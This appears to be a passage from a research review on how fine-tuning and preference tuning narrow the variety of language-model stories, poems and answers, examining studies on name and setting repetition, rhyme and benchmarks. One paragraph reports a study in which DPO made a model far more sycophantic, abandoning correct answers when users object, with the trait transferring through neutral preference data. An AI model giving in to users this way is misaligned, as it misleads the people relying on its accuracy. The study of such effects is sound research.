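The number of distinct answers fell steadily with size for Gemma but not for Llama, whose 405B model gave more than its 70B model. The Llama models also come from three releases, so size is not the only difference between them. Most of the leading closed models were even more repetitive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers and GPT-4o averaged 2.88, slightly more than the 2.65 of the smaller GPT-4o mini.

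The public NoveltyBench leaderboard gives counts exactly one higher for every model. The lower figures are probably right, because the maintainers of Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of tests for AI models, reran the benchmark on GPT-4o mini and got 2.62. The ranking of the models is the same either way.

### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that, within a family, larger tuned models tend to give less varied answers. They used different tasks and different definitions of variety, so the trend is unlikely to come from the quirks of one classifier or one list of attributes. The studies are not fully independent, though, because both tested Llama 3. Springer and colleagues added the Qwen2.5 family. They also added the base models, so only their study supports the claim that the gap between base and tuned models widens with size.

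*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some further support. It applied the same classifier to 18 tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, mostly asking each for a list of as many answers as possible. Smaller models again gave more distinct answers. In a check on 100 new pairs of answers, the classifier agreed with human labels 88% of the time, somewhat better than on its original test.

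### Narrow examples, closely fitted

Springer and colleagues attribute the size effect to the examples that models imitate during SFT. They divide the writing of an answer y to a prompt x into a choice of content z, such as a plot and setting, and a choice of words to express it:

P(y | x) = ∫ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z) dz.

Developers want SFT to change Q, so that the model responds well whatever the content. But the model also learns what content to write from the example answers, and if they contain only a few kinds of story, it learns to write only those. Larger models fit the examples more closely, so on this account the range of their stories narrows more.

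To test this, Springer and colleagues trained their own models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on the roughly 940,000 SFT examples from Tülu 3. Models that assigned a higher probability to held-out examples wrote less varied stories. Variety also fell as the number of training examples rose. Both results fit the account but don't prove it, because training on more examples also means more updates away from the model's starting weights.

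A better test kept the number of examples at about 200,000 and changed only their breadth. The examples were stories by GPT-4o mini, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics or, in separate runs, over 8, 12 or 23 authorial personas. Models fine-tuned on narrower examples wrote narrower stories. This is good evidence that a lack of variety in the examples carries over to the output. But Springer and colleagues ran the test only on the 2.5B model, so the evidence for a link to model size is still correlational.

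The size effect is weak in their own models. From the smallest model to the largest, the story entropies were 8.24, 8.47 and 8.56 before SFT and 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88 after it. Variety in the tuned models didn't fall with size, and SFT reduced it most in the middle model. If these entropies are in bits, SFT cut the effective number of labels per attribute by factors of about 2.6, 3.6 and 3.2. These models cover a much smaller range of sizes than the public models, so variety might still decline in larger ones.

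Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that training on more examples need not reduce variety. They fine-tuned four small tuned models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys, then compared how often two answers matched when they came from a model and when they came from people. Before this training, three of the models typically produced 1.6 to 2.9 times as many matches as people. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median match rate for every model on every survey was within 10% of the human level. On programming problems, two of the models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning made them less so. SFT thus moved variety towards that of the examples whether a model started above or below it, as one would expect if models learn the variety of whatever they imitate.

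Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the two can differ. If C is the probability that two independent answers match, p the distribution of the examples and q that of the model, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

A model that fits the examples almost perfectly must therefore have almost the same variety as the examples. The bound is useful for a survey question with a few possible answers but not for a story. An error of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, and the square root of 5 is greater than 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

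Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue instead that SFT mostly reveals preferences the base model already had. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics to be tested. The tuned model still favoured a particular image for four of the five topics, such as a shadow for doubt. Adding one example with the model's favourite image for each topic raised that image's share to between 48 and 92%. Adding one example that compared language to a potluck, or nostalgia to a cupcake, had no such effect.

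Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That is too strong, because in their own follow-up, five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to adopt it. The two accounts are compatible if the base model's preferences determine what a few examples can bring out, but a large, narrow set of examples can override those preferences.

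Neither set of training experiments isolates the effect of preference tuning. They show that SFT alone can narrow a model's output, but the official Qwen and Llama assistants also went through preference tuning, which may account for part of the decline in their variety with size. Which stage matters more seems to vary with the data. For instance, Karouzos and colleagues found a larger drop in variety at DPO than at SFT in the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning.

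As a remedy, Springer and colleagues pretrained models on text with content tags and stopped SFT from changing how the models choose the tags. On stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the 2.5B tuned model and its base model.

### Better answers from larger models

Larger tuned models give less varied answers, but each answer tends to be better. When Zhang and colleagues set the user's patience to zero, so that only the first answer counted, larger models scored higher. As patience rose, their scores fell faster than those of smaller models. At a patience of 0.8, the smallest Gemma model gave the most distinct answers and had the highest utility in its family. The smallest Llama model also gave the most distinct answers in its family, but it had the lowest utility.

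Shypula and colleagues found that larger models wrote slightly less varied stories when quality was ignored, but scored higher on a measure that combines variety and quality. This measure multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of each, so higher quality can outweigh a smaller difference. For example, if a small model's stories all have a quality of 0.5 and differ by 0.6 on average, while a large model's all have a quality of 0.7 and differ by 0.5, the small model scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15 and the large one 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.245.

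Liu and colleagues score a model by adding up the quality of its distinct answers and dividing by the highest possible total. Quality counts only once in this score, which gives large models less of an advantage. On the WildChat prompts, average quality rose from 2.5 for the 1B Llama model to 4.0 for the 70B one, but OLMo 2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, had the best score. It gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of only 3 out of 10. On the handwritten prompts, mid-sized models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B scored best.

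*How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) found that Llama models with 70 billion parameters met the requirements for a molecule more often than those with 8 billion, but produced a narrower range of molecules. The larger models also scored lower on a combined measure meant to exclude variety that came from failed attempts. The 70B version of Llama 3 scored 0.205 and the 8B version 0.556, and the gap was similar for Llama 3.1. It is uncertain whether the same is true of fiction, since the requirements for a story are much looser.

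## Twenty thousand answers to "Write a story"

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four tuned models for a story and gave them no other instructions. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, GPT-5.4-Mini from OpenAI and the 7B reasoning version of OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). Each model answered five nearly identical prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contain the word "lighthouse" and 26.5% contain the name "Elias".

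### Eleven words

To find the vocabulary the stories share, Hamilton and Mimno had a small GPT model list each story's character names, settings and professions. They kept the most widespread word of each type from every story and dropped words that fewer than half the models used, which left 663 words. They then used a changepoint analysis, which looks for abrupt drops in a ranked list, to pick out a core of 11. These are the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories.

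Some of that coverage is inevitable, because Hamilton and Mimno chose the words from the same stories in which they counted them. Running the same procedure on human stories would give a natural baseline, but they don't report doing this. They did count the 11 words in 272,600 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where "lighthouse" appears in 0.09% and "Elias" in 0.02%. Those rates are far lower than in the models' stories, but the human writers were responding to specific premises. People told only to write a story might also fall back on a few stock settings, but they surely wouldn't use lighthouses half the time.

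The pooled percentages combine models that differ widely. "Elias" occurs 10,752 times per million words in Gemini's stories and 9 times in Claude's. "Mara" appears mostly in GPT's stories and "Elara" mostly in OLMo's. "Lighthouse" is common in all four models' stories, ranging from 1,328 times per million words for GPT to 9,012 for Claude. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The models therefore share a setting and a tendency to settle on a favourite name more than they share the names themselves.

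Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found much the same with 20 models that wrote stories in four languages from sets of five pictograms. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in every language, but the most frequent names differed greatly between models. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most frequent names, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from about 7% to under 2%, and other names became common, such as Hemlock in Gemma's stories.

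### The search for a source

Hamilton and Mimno could trace the words only for OLMo, because its developer, AI2, is the only one that publishes its training data. They compared the stories with 2,700 contemporary English novels, the fiction in OLMo 3's web text and 78,958 stories in its post-training data. They used a classifier to separate fiction from other text, but a quarter of the test passages it labelled as fiction were something else.

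Hamilton and Mimno compare these sources with the stories of all four models combined. The table uses only OLMo's stories because they are a better match for OLMo's training data. All figures are occurrences per million words.

| | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories | OLMo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
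| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| librarian | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.5 | 304 |
| conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

Post-training data are a plausible source for the names, because "Elara" is 90 times as common there as in web fiction. They are a much less obvious source for the lighthouse keeper. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in web fiction, and "keeper" is less common in them. But OLMo uses "lighthouse" almost 200 times as often as the word appears in its post-training stories.

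Just under 4% of the post-training stories (3,053 of 78,958) contain a core word. Many of the others are fan fiction, and some contain adult content or crude humour. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment teaches models to avoid such material and copyrighted characters, which leaves them with the "safest" stories. This may be part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be all of it. Even if only a tenth of the stories were safe and those included every story with a core word, core words would appear in just 39% of the safe stories, so something else would still have to make them more common.

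### Does the trail lead to preference data?

Core words appear in 3.0% of the 68,674 SFT stories, 8.0% of the 6,876 DPO stories and 10.9% of the 3,408 RL stories. Hamilton and Mimno note that the words do occur in preference data, and think it likely that all current models have trained on such data. The rising share fits this idea but is weak evidence. SFT still supplies the most examples, with 2,092 stories containing core words against 548 for DPO and 370 for RL. These counts add up to 3,010, slightly fewer than the total Hamilton and Mimno give.

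The figure for RL also seems to come almost entirely from one dataset. Two datasets in Hamilton and Mimno's breakdown, with 3,401 stories between them, have names that match the RL data. Core words appear in 20.4% of the stories in the dataset of instructions with multiple constraints, but in only 1.9% of those in the general mix, a lower share than in SFT. That low share is a little surprising, because Ettinger and colleagues thinned out the fan fiction in the RL chat data by capping any single character at ten instances. In any case, the model writes its own answers during RL, so the words in the dataset are not examples for it to imitate.

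For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the preferred answers, but the training does little to promote a name that is equally common in the rejected ones. Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B wrote all the answer pairs for the reasoning version of OLMo, and that DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers to the SFT chat prompts. OLMo may have inherited its lighthouses from these models. Stock characters can spread this way. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a default character of Claude Sonnet's, turned up in models fine-tuned on Claude's text about five unrelated subjects.

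Hamilton and Mimno located documents that contain the words, but did not show that training on those documents makes a model use them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore overstate the work when they describe it as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents.

They also didn't sample a base model, although OLMo 3's is public. Their counts for web fiction can't replace this test, because a base model's choice of words depends on the preceding text. "Lighthouse" may be rare in fiction generally but common in documents where a story follows "Write a story". Giving the same opening to the base model and every later checkpoint would show when each word became frequent. If the base model already mentioned lighthouses unusually often, post-training would have amplified an existing tendency, as Fortier and colleagues argue happens with metaphors. Future base models may well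 have this tendency, since Elias stories are spreading through self-published books and fake news sites, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026).

To establish a cause, someone would have to retrain the model on altered data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this for a different trait in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In the 7B version of OLMo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. When they repeated the DPO stage on the answer pairs written by the two Qwen models, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell to 0.6%. The DPO data contained no overt examples of the behaviour, and SFT on the preferred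 answers alone produced less than half of the increase. Qwen3 32B gives in to users far more often than Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO passed this difference on to OLMo through answers about other things.

No one has tested whether a tendency to write about lighthouses can spread this way. If it can, counting words in the training stories could miss the cause. A retraining experiment would therefore need two variations, one that removes the stories containing core words and one that keeps the prompts but uses answers written by different models.

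### Ten models and Reddit's writers

A model could avoid all 11 words and still tell the same story every time. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) instead compared themes, events and outcomes, with annotators told to ignore names, style and concrete settings. The study used 44 prompts from WritingPrompts, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words. Both stories had at least 100 upvotes and were posted within 15 minutes of each other, which made copying less likely. Ten tuned models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and three OLMo 3 7B checkpoints, wrote two stories for each prompt.

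An annotator read one story as a reference and decided which of two others was closer to it. Two people judged each of 100 such triplets and agreed on 86. When a model wrote the reference and the other two stories were by a human and a different model, they chose the model's story 91% of the time. Even when a human wrote the reference, they judged a model's story closer than another human's in 8 of 11 triplets.

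For a larger comparison of 53,240 triplets, Thennal D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 summarize each story's theme, events and outcome, then compared embeddings of the summaries. This method agreed with the human annotators 82% of the time. For most models, when one of the two candidates was by the same model as the reference story, it was closer to the reference in 80 to 90% of cases. When a human wrote the reference, the other human story was closer in only 30.8% of cases.

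If models write something close to an average story, we would expect a person's story to resemble a machine's more than another person's. Suppose human stories scatter around a centre, at an average squared distance of 1 from it. Two of them picked at random are then an average squared distance of 2 apart, while a story at the centre is at a squared distance of only 1 from them on average. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret the results for the leading closed models this way.

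But the percentages depend on which models the human stories are compared with, so they don't measure variety on a fixed scale. When GPT-5 was the judge and only its most confident judgements were counted, the figure for the same human stories was 6.8% against closed models, 21.6% against open models of around 30 billion parameters and 50% against the OLMo 7B checkpoints. The requirement of 100 upvotes may also have favoured unusual stories, which would exaggerate how varied people's writing is.

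The objection that one model is being compared with several authors is weaker here, because stories by different models were also more alike than stories by different people. But models trained on similar data are less independent of each other than strangers on Reddit are.

Thennal D K and Hatzel left out the OLMo base model because its stories were incoherent and ran over the word limit. Among the ten tuned models, the SFT checkpoint had the lowest self-similarity, at 62.6%. The later checkpoints were more repetitive, so the DPO effect seen in continuations also appears in whole stories. Raising the temperature did little to make their stories more varied. Any loss of variety between the base model and SFT remains unmeasured.

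### How often a plot recurs

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) examined the repetition of plot elements. In a very short story by Kafka, a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 continued the story 100 times from just before the reply. In 50 continuations the policeman told the man to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. None of the continuations resembled Kafka's ending.

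To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues used 50 WritingPrompts stories and 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes, and had GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B write their own stories from the same starting points. They divided every story into segments of 50 or 30 words. At each boundary they cut the story off and had the model write 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then checked whether the plot of each later segment of the original story also occurred in them. If pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations from cut j that contain the plot of segment i, the segment's score is

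SGᵢ = −Σⱼ λʲ ln pᵢⱼ / Σⱼ λʲ, for j from 1 to i − 1.

With λ at 0.9, an echo counts for more if the model produced it after seeing less of the story. A high score means the plot element is rare. The scores correlated moderately (0.55) with how surprising four readers found the segments of nine Llama stories.

Human stories scored more than 6 points higher on average than Llama's. Plots also recurred across models. Scoring some of Llama's stories against GPT-4's continuations instead of Llama's own raised the scores by only 0.6 points for the episode summaries and 1.6 for WritingPrompts.

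The size of the human advantage is hard to interpret. A segment that recurs in one of 20 continuations at every cut scores 3.0, while segments in the paper's example score as much as 13.82. That is the negative logarithm of one in a million, so it appears to be a substitute score for segments with no echoes. If so, a segment with no echoes scores nearly 11 points more than a segment with one, and the average depends heavily on which substitute is used.

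A more basic limitation is that Xu and colleagues checked only model continuations for elements of the human stories. A high score shows that GPT-4 or Llama rarely comes up with what a person wrote, but it doesn't show that people rarely come up with the same thing as each other. A hundred people who had never read Kafka might also tell the man to take the second left. Their continuations would be the right baseline, but the study has only one human version of each story.

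### Gaps that tuning did not cause

Xu and colleagues didn't test a base model either, although Llama 3 70B has a public one. The gap in variety between people and a tuned model includes both what the base model already lacked and what post-training removed. For instance, when Llama 3.1 8B continued *New Yorker* stories, its style varied less than half as much as the human authors' did, but no less after tuning than before. A study that compared only people and the tuned model would have found a large shortfall, none of which came from tuning.

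Comparing a model only with human writing can also hide the effects of tuning. Tuning reduced conflict, surprise and curiosity in the same model's versions of the workshop and amateur stories, but all three stayed above the human level, so the model would seem to have lost nothing. Human baselines are still needed to tell whether a model's stories are more alike than people's, which matters to readers, but finding out whether tuning made them more alike requires comparing checkpoints from before and after it.

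## Poems: a judged contest and a corpus of 1.1 million

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, used poems and human judges to compare the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with two tuned versions. The tuned versions were Llama-Instruct, which is Meta's own assistant, and Tülu 3, which was trained from the same base with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each model wrote four-line poems on everyday topics.

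### Twelve contests

West and Potts held poetry contests on four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, they took five random poems from each model and showed crowdworkers pairs of these 15 poems. The workers picked the more original poem in some contests, the more pleasant one in others and the one they preferred in the rest. The four topics and three criteria made 12 contests of 60 comparisons each, or 720 comparisons in all. West and Potts then ranked the 15 poems in each contest using a statistical model that estimated each poem's strength from its wins and losses. They counted only the top poem in each contest, because people usually judge art by its best examples.

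| Contests won | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasantness | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Across the full rankings, preference had an average correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models, even though one of its poems won a preference contest.

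The poems printed in the paper illustrate the difference. The base model's winning coffee poem is about adenosine and neurotransmitters. One tuned model began all five of its sleep poems with "Softly", and one began three of its five coffee poems with the same line about a rich aroma, though the paper is inconsistent about which tuned model wrote the coffee poems. All ten of the tuned models' sleep poems rhyme, compared with two of the base model's five. But one of those two, an imitation of Romantic verse that uses "thy" to address sleep, won the originality contest. It only had to stand out from the 14 other sleep poems the judges compared it with.

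### A route from preferences to convention

West and Potts suggest that the link between preference and pleasantness may explain why tuned models write as they do. If people prefer pleasant poems, RLHF will make such poems more common without giving original poems the same advantage. Even a slight preference for pleasantness could have this effect, because the RLHF optimum steeply favours higher rewards.

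Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe a similar mechanism, which they call typicality bias. They propose that raters favour familiar text, and write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + noise,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the probability that the model assigned to it before preference tuning, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the RLHF objective gives the optimum

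π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several poems are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, and only the power γ changes their relative chances. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the poems that were already likely become even more likely. With γ = 2, for example, a poem that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely.

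To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using another base model. This is good evidence that raters reward something correlated with typical text, but weaker evidence that they prefer typicality itself, because equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A muddled answer, for instance, is both less probable and less helpful. HelpSteer's ratings also concern helpfulness in general, not poetry.

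The poetry contests have a similar problem. Ten of the 15 poems in each contest came from tuned models. If those poems were more competent, they would tend to rank higher for both pleasantness and preference, and the two rankings would correlate even if the judges had no special liking for pleasant poems. A correlation among the base model's poems alone would be more convincing, since preference tuning has to start from what the base model can write.

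### What 60 poems can show

The contests involved only 60 poems, and each poem took part in an average of eight comparisons per contest. If every poem had an equal chance of winning, the base model would win all four originality contests about 1.2% of the time, so that result is unlikely to be luck. Its failure to win any pleasantness contest is much weaker evidence, because it would happen by chance about 20% of the time. The correlation of 0.34 is also higher than chance would usually produce with four rankings of 15 poems, while −0.08 is indistinguishable from zero. The results therefore show only that originality didn't noticeably help, not that people dislike it.

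A bigger problem for judging variety is that a contest measures only its winner. A model whose poems differ widely in originality can win even if most of them are ordinary, and West and Potts don't report how the base model's other poems ranked for originality. Even if they had all ranked highly, they could still have been alike. Five nearly identical poems about neurotransmitters could all seem original next to ten about rich aromas. West and Potts also don't report checking whether the winning lines already existed on the web.

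The contests also can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT. West and Potts used versions of Tülu 3 that stop after SFT or DPO in their tests on random numbers and games, where the SFT version usually stayed closest to the base model, but they left both versions out of the poetry contests. They also worded the base model's prompts slightly differently.

### Rhyme as a default

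Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, generated 5,700 poems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 24 forms and styles and compared them with 3,700 poems from two large poetry websites. The models could produce sonnets, villanelles and sestinas of the right length, but their poems were much more uniform than the human ones and tended strongly towards rhyme, four-line stanzas, iambic metre and words such as "heart", "embrace", "echo" and "whisper".

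A later study of rhyme, Heuser's *Cultural Collapse* (2025), included a matched pair. Heuser first collected 15,018 poems from nine assistants using 22 prompts. He counted a poem as rhymed if at least four lines in ten rhymed, a rule that agreed well with existing human labels. When the prompt didn't mention rhyme, 93 to 99% of the models' poems rhymed. Two of these six prompts asked for four-line or two-line stanzas, which may have encouraged rhyme a little. Even when the prompt asked for unrhymed verse, the models rhymed 53% of the time on average, from 25% for Llama to 88% for Gemini Pro. In the literary collections Heuser used for comparison, 84 to 91% of poems rhymed until the late nineteenth century, but only 4% of those by postwar poets did.

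Heuser then gave models the first five lines of historical poems and had them write the rest. After he removed completions that the models seemed to have memorized, Llama 3.1's tuned version rhymed in about 60% of its completions of postwar poems and its base version in about 10%. The tuned version also rhymed more than the base version for every earlier period.

This is the clearest evidence that tuning affects the form of a model's poems. It is still ambiguous, because a base model that rhymes badly or drifts out of verse would also get a low score. That could explain why the base version rhymed less even when completing poems from centuries in which nearly everyone rhymed. Heuser attributes the tuned version's behaviour to RLHF, but West and Potts say Meta tuned Llama 3.1 with a combination of SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of several answers. The comparison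 doesn't show which of these steps matters.

Heuser also tested whether training data could explain the preference for rhyme. He identified historical poems that appeared in a public training dataset, or that closed models showed signs of having memorized, and found that they were no more likely to rhyme than the others. This rules out a bias in which literary poems the developers included, but not an effect of song lyrics, greeting cards and amateur verse, which his collections don't cover. The base model's low rate of rhyme is more informative, because that model trained on the same text as the tuned version.

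Typicality bias could produce the rise from 10 to 60%, even though it should favour whatever the base model already does most often, because the formula applies to whole poems, not to categories. Suppose the base model could write 10 stock rhymed endings with a probability of 1% each, and 900 unrhymed endings with a probability of 0.1% each. Rhymed endings would then make up 10% of its output. Setting γ = 2 squares and rescales every probability, which raises the rhymed share to 53%. Rhymed poems can therefore go from a small minority to a majority if each one is more predictable than each unrhymed poem. A direct preference for rhyme among raters would have the same effect, and Heuser's data can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

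Variety can increase as rhyme becomes more common. If poems are sorted only by whether they rhyme, a rhyme rate of 10% gives an effective number of 1.4 kinds of poem, while a rate of 60% gives almost 2. By this narrow measure, the tuned version's completions of postwar poems were more varied than the base version's. Variety is much lower when the prompt just asks for a poem, since a rate of 95% gives an effective number of 1.2, but Heuser didn't give those prompts to the base model.

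### Models that rhymed too little

Some language models rhyme less than human poets do. In *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation*, Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024) trained 36 models on English or German quatrains, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with no preference tuning on the poems. They generated 1,000 poems with each model and compared the distribution of rhyme schemes with that of the human quatrains. Fewer than 15% of the human quatrains had no rhyme at all, but the share was much higher for most of the models.

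Models fitted the human distribution better when their training examples were labelled for rhyme and metre. Even so, those models rarely used the AABB scheme, which is common in the human poems. All five sleep poems that began with "Softly", each written by Llama-Instruct or Tülu 3, used AABB.

The models' poems also varied less in meaning than the human poems. Chen and colleagues used an encoder to find each English poem's closest match within its own set. The average similarity between a poem and its closest match was 0.48 for the human poems and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the models. Within a single quatrain, most models varied their words about as much as the human poets did, but across a whole sample they repeated themselves more. Imitation training alone produced these shortfalls in variety, but it is less likely to explain the assistants' tendency to rhyme, because most of Chen and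 colleagues' models rhymed too little.

### Sixteen models, fifteen forms and 248 topics

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) measured repetition on a much larger scale. They paired each of 15 poetic forms with each of 248 topics from the Poetry Foundation's collection, which gave 3,720 combinations, such as a haiku about incarceration. Nineteen models each wrote a prompt for every combination, so that no single wording would dominate the results. Sixteen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then answered every prompt, producing about 1.13 million poems. These 16 models came from the Qwen3, Llama, Ministral, Gemma, OLMo and GPT-OSS families.

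Matthews and Hamilton compared poems that the same model wrote in the same form and on the same topic, dividing the number of content words that two poems shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.159 for haiku and 0.082 for couplets, and every other form fell between 0.10 and 0.136. If two haiku each had ten distinct content words, a score of 0.159 would mean that they shared nearly three. The scores for different forms aren't strictly comparable, because overlap depends on the length of the poems and a short poem has little room for words beyond its topic. Still, the overlap in every form was higher than among poems drawn at random from different forms.

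Models from different families also produced similar poems. Asked for a haiku about incarceration, OLMo 3.1 32B began with "Cold stone walls confine" and Llama 3.2 3B with "Cold steel walls confine". Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other wording was specific to one family. Gemma models used "plea" in 26 to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. The stories showed a similar pattern, with several models using a lighthouse but differing in the names they used most often.

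Many models added titles without being asked, and seven of the ten most common titles began with "The Weight of". "The Weight of Light" appeared on 1,219 poems by 11 models.

Larger models weren't consistently more repetitive, unlike in the experiments on stories and open-ended requests. The two smallest Qwen3 models had the highest word overlap of all 16, and larger models used more distinct rhymes. These measures only cover words, though, and a model with a larger vocabulary could still express a narrower range of ideas.

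### The long tail

To study rhyme, Matthews and Hamilton looked up the last word of each line in a pronouncing dictionary and recorded rhymes between lines no more than two apart. The number of distinct rhyming pairs ranged from 9,817 for Qwen3 4B to 20,077 for Gemma 3 27B. But the most common 1% of pairs, about 100 to 200 per model, made up 30.7 to 49.8% of all occurrences. For content words, the most common 1% made up 46.3 to 61.5%.

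Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are "lazy", meaning that they can produce thousands of rhymes but rely on a few. A reader of ten poems will mostly see the common rhymes, but someone who samples thousands of poems, or finds a prompt that makes the rare rhymes more likely, can get much more variety from the same model.

Some of the tail is less useful than its size suggests. In the Ministral family, 35% of the vocabulary appears in no other family's poems, largely because the models inserted French words. OLMo's unusual words include "unwavsystem", apparently a formatting error in "unwav'ring". Qwen models used "unrelentless" in 20 poems. The count of rhyming pairs also includes accidental rhymes in unrhymed poems, although the two-line limit removes many of them.

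The existence of a tail doesn't show how tuning affected it either, because all 16 models were tuned. As with the lighthouse stories, the base models may already have had the same favourites. Several of these models have public base versions, which could be tested by having them continue a page of haiku or a poem's opening lines, as in Heuser's experiment.

### A human corpus 49 times smaller

Matthews and Hamilton also analysed 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 11.87% of occurrences, and the most common 1% of words made up 24.89%. Both figures are far lower than those for any of the models. But each model wrote about 70,000 poems, 49 times as many as the human corpus contains, and this difference alone can produce a large gap.

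Suppose a poet takes half of all rhymes from 100 stock pairs and the other half from 9,900 rare ones, using the pairs within each group equally often. In a very large body of work, all 10,000 pairs appear, so the most common 1% are the 100 stock pairs, which make up 50% of the rhymes. A collection with only 5,000 rhymes would contain about 2,200 of the rare pairs, most of them once. The most common 1% would then be 23 pairs, which make up about 15% of the rhymes. The score falls from 50% to about 15% because the collection is smaller, even though the poet's habits are the same.

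Matthews and Hamilton warn that the human corpus is much smaller and has a different balance of forms and topics, and call it only an approximate baseline. A fairer comparison would repeatedly draw 1,442 poems from each model, matched to the human poems by form and topic, and recalculate the scores. Even then, it would compare one model with many published poets, whose work the Poetry Foundation selected partly for its quality.

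The share of poems that contain a particular word or opening doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't systematically rise with the size of the corpus. Probably no mixed human collection has 16.8% of its poems beginning with the same three words. Matthews and Hamilton don't report these shares for the human poems, although their corpus is large enough to estimate them. They also suggest that models approach human diversity when the prompt is unusual, but their human baseline can't be used to test this because it pools all the poems.

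### Haiku and jokes

Studies of other short forms rarely include base models, and some don't measure variety at all. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) had 144 students at Japanese universities judge haiku by people and by six tuned models. The students did little better than chance at telling whether a haiku by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 was human. They tended to think a haiku was human when they rated it higher for qualities such as fluency and poeticness, but these ratings didn't help them identify the real author.

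The students judged each poem separately, so a model could do well on such a test while writing nearly the same haiku every time. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues more generally that benchmarks which score one output at a time don't penalize repetition, and that ordinary raters prefer tuned models' poems because of their narrowness.

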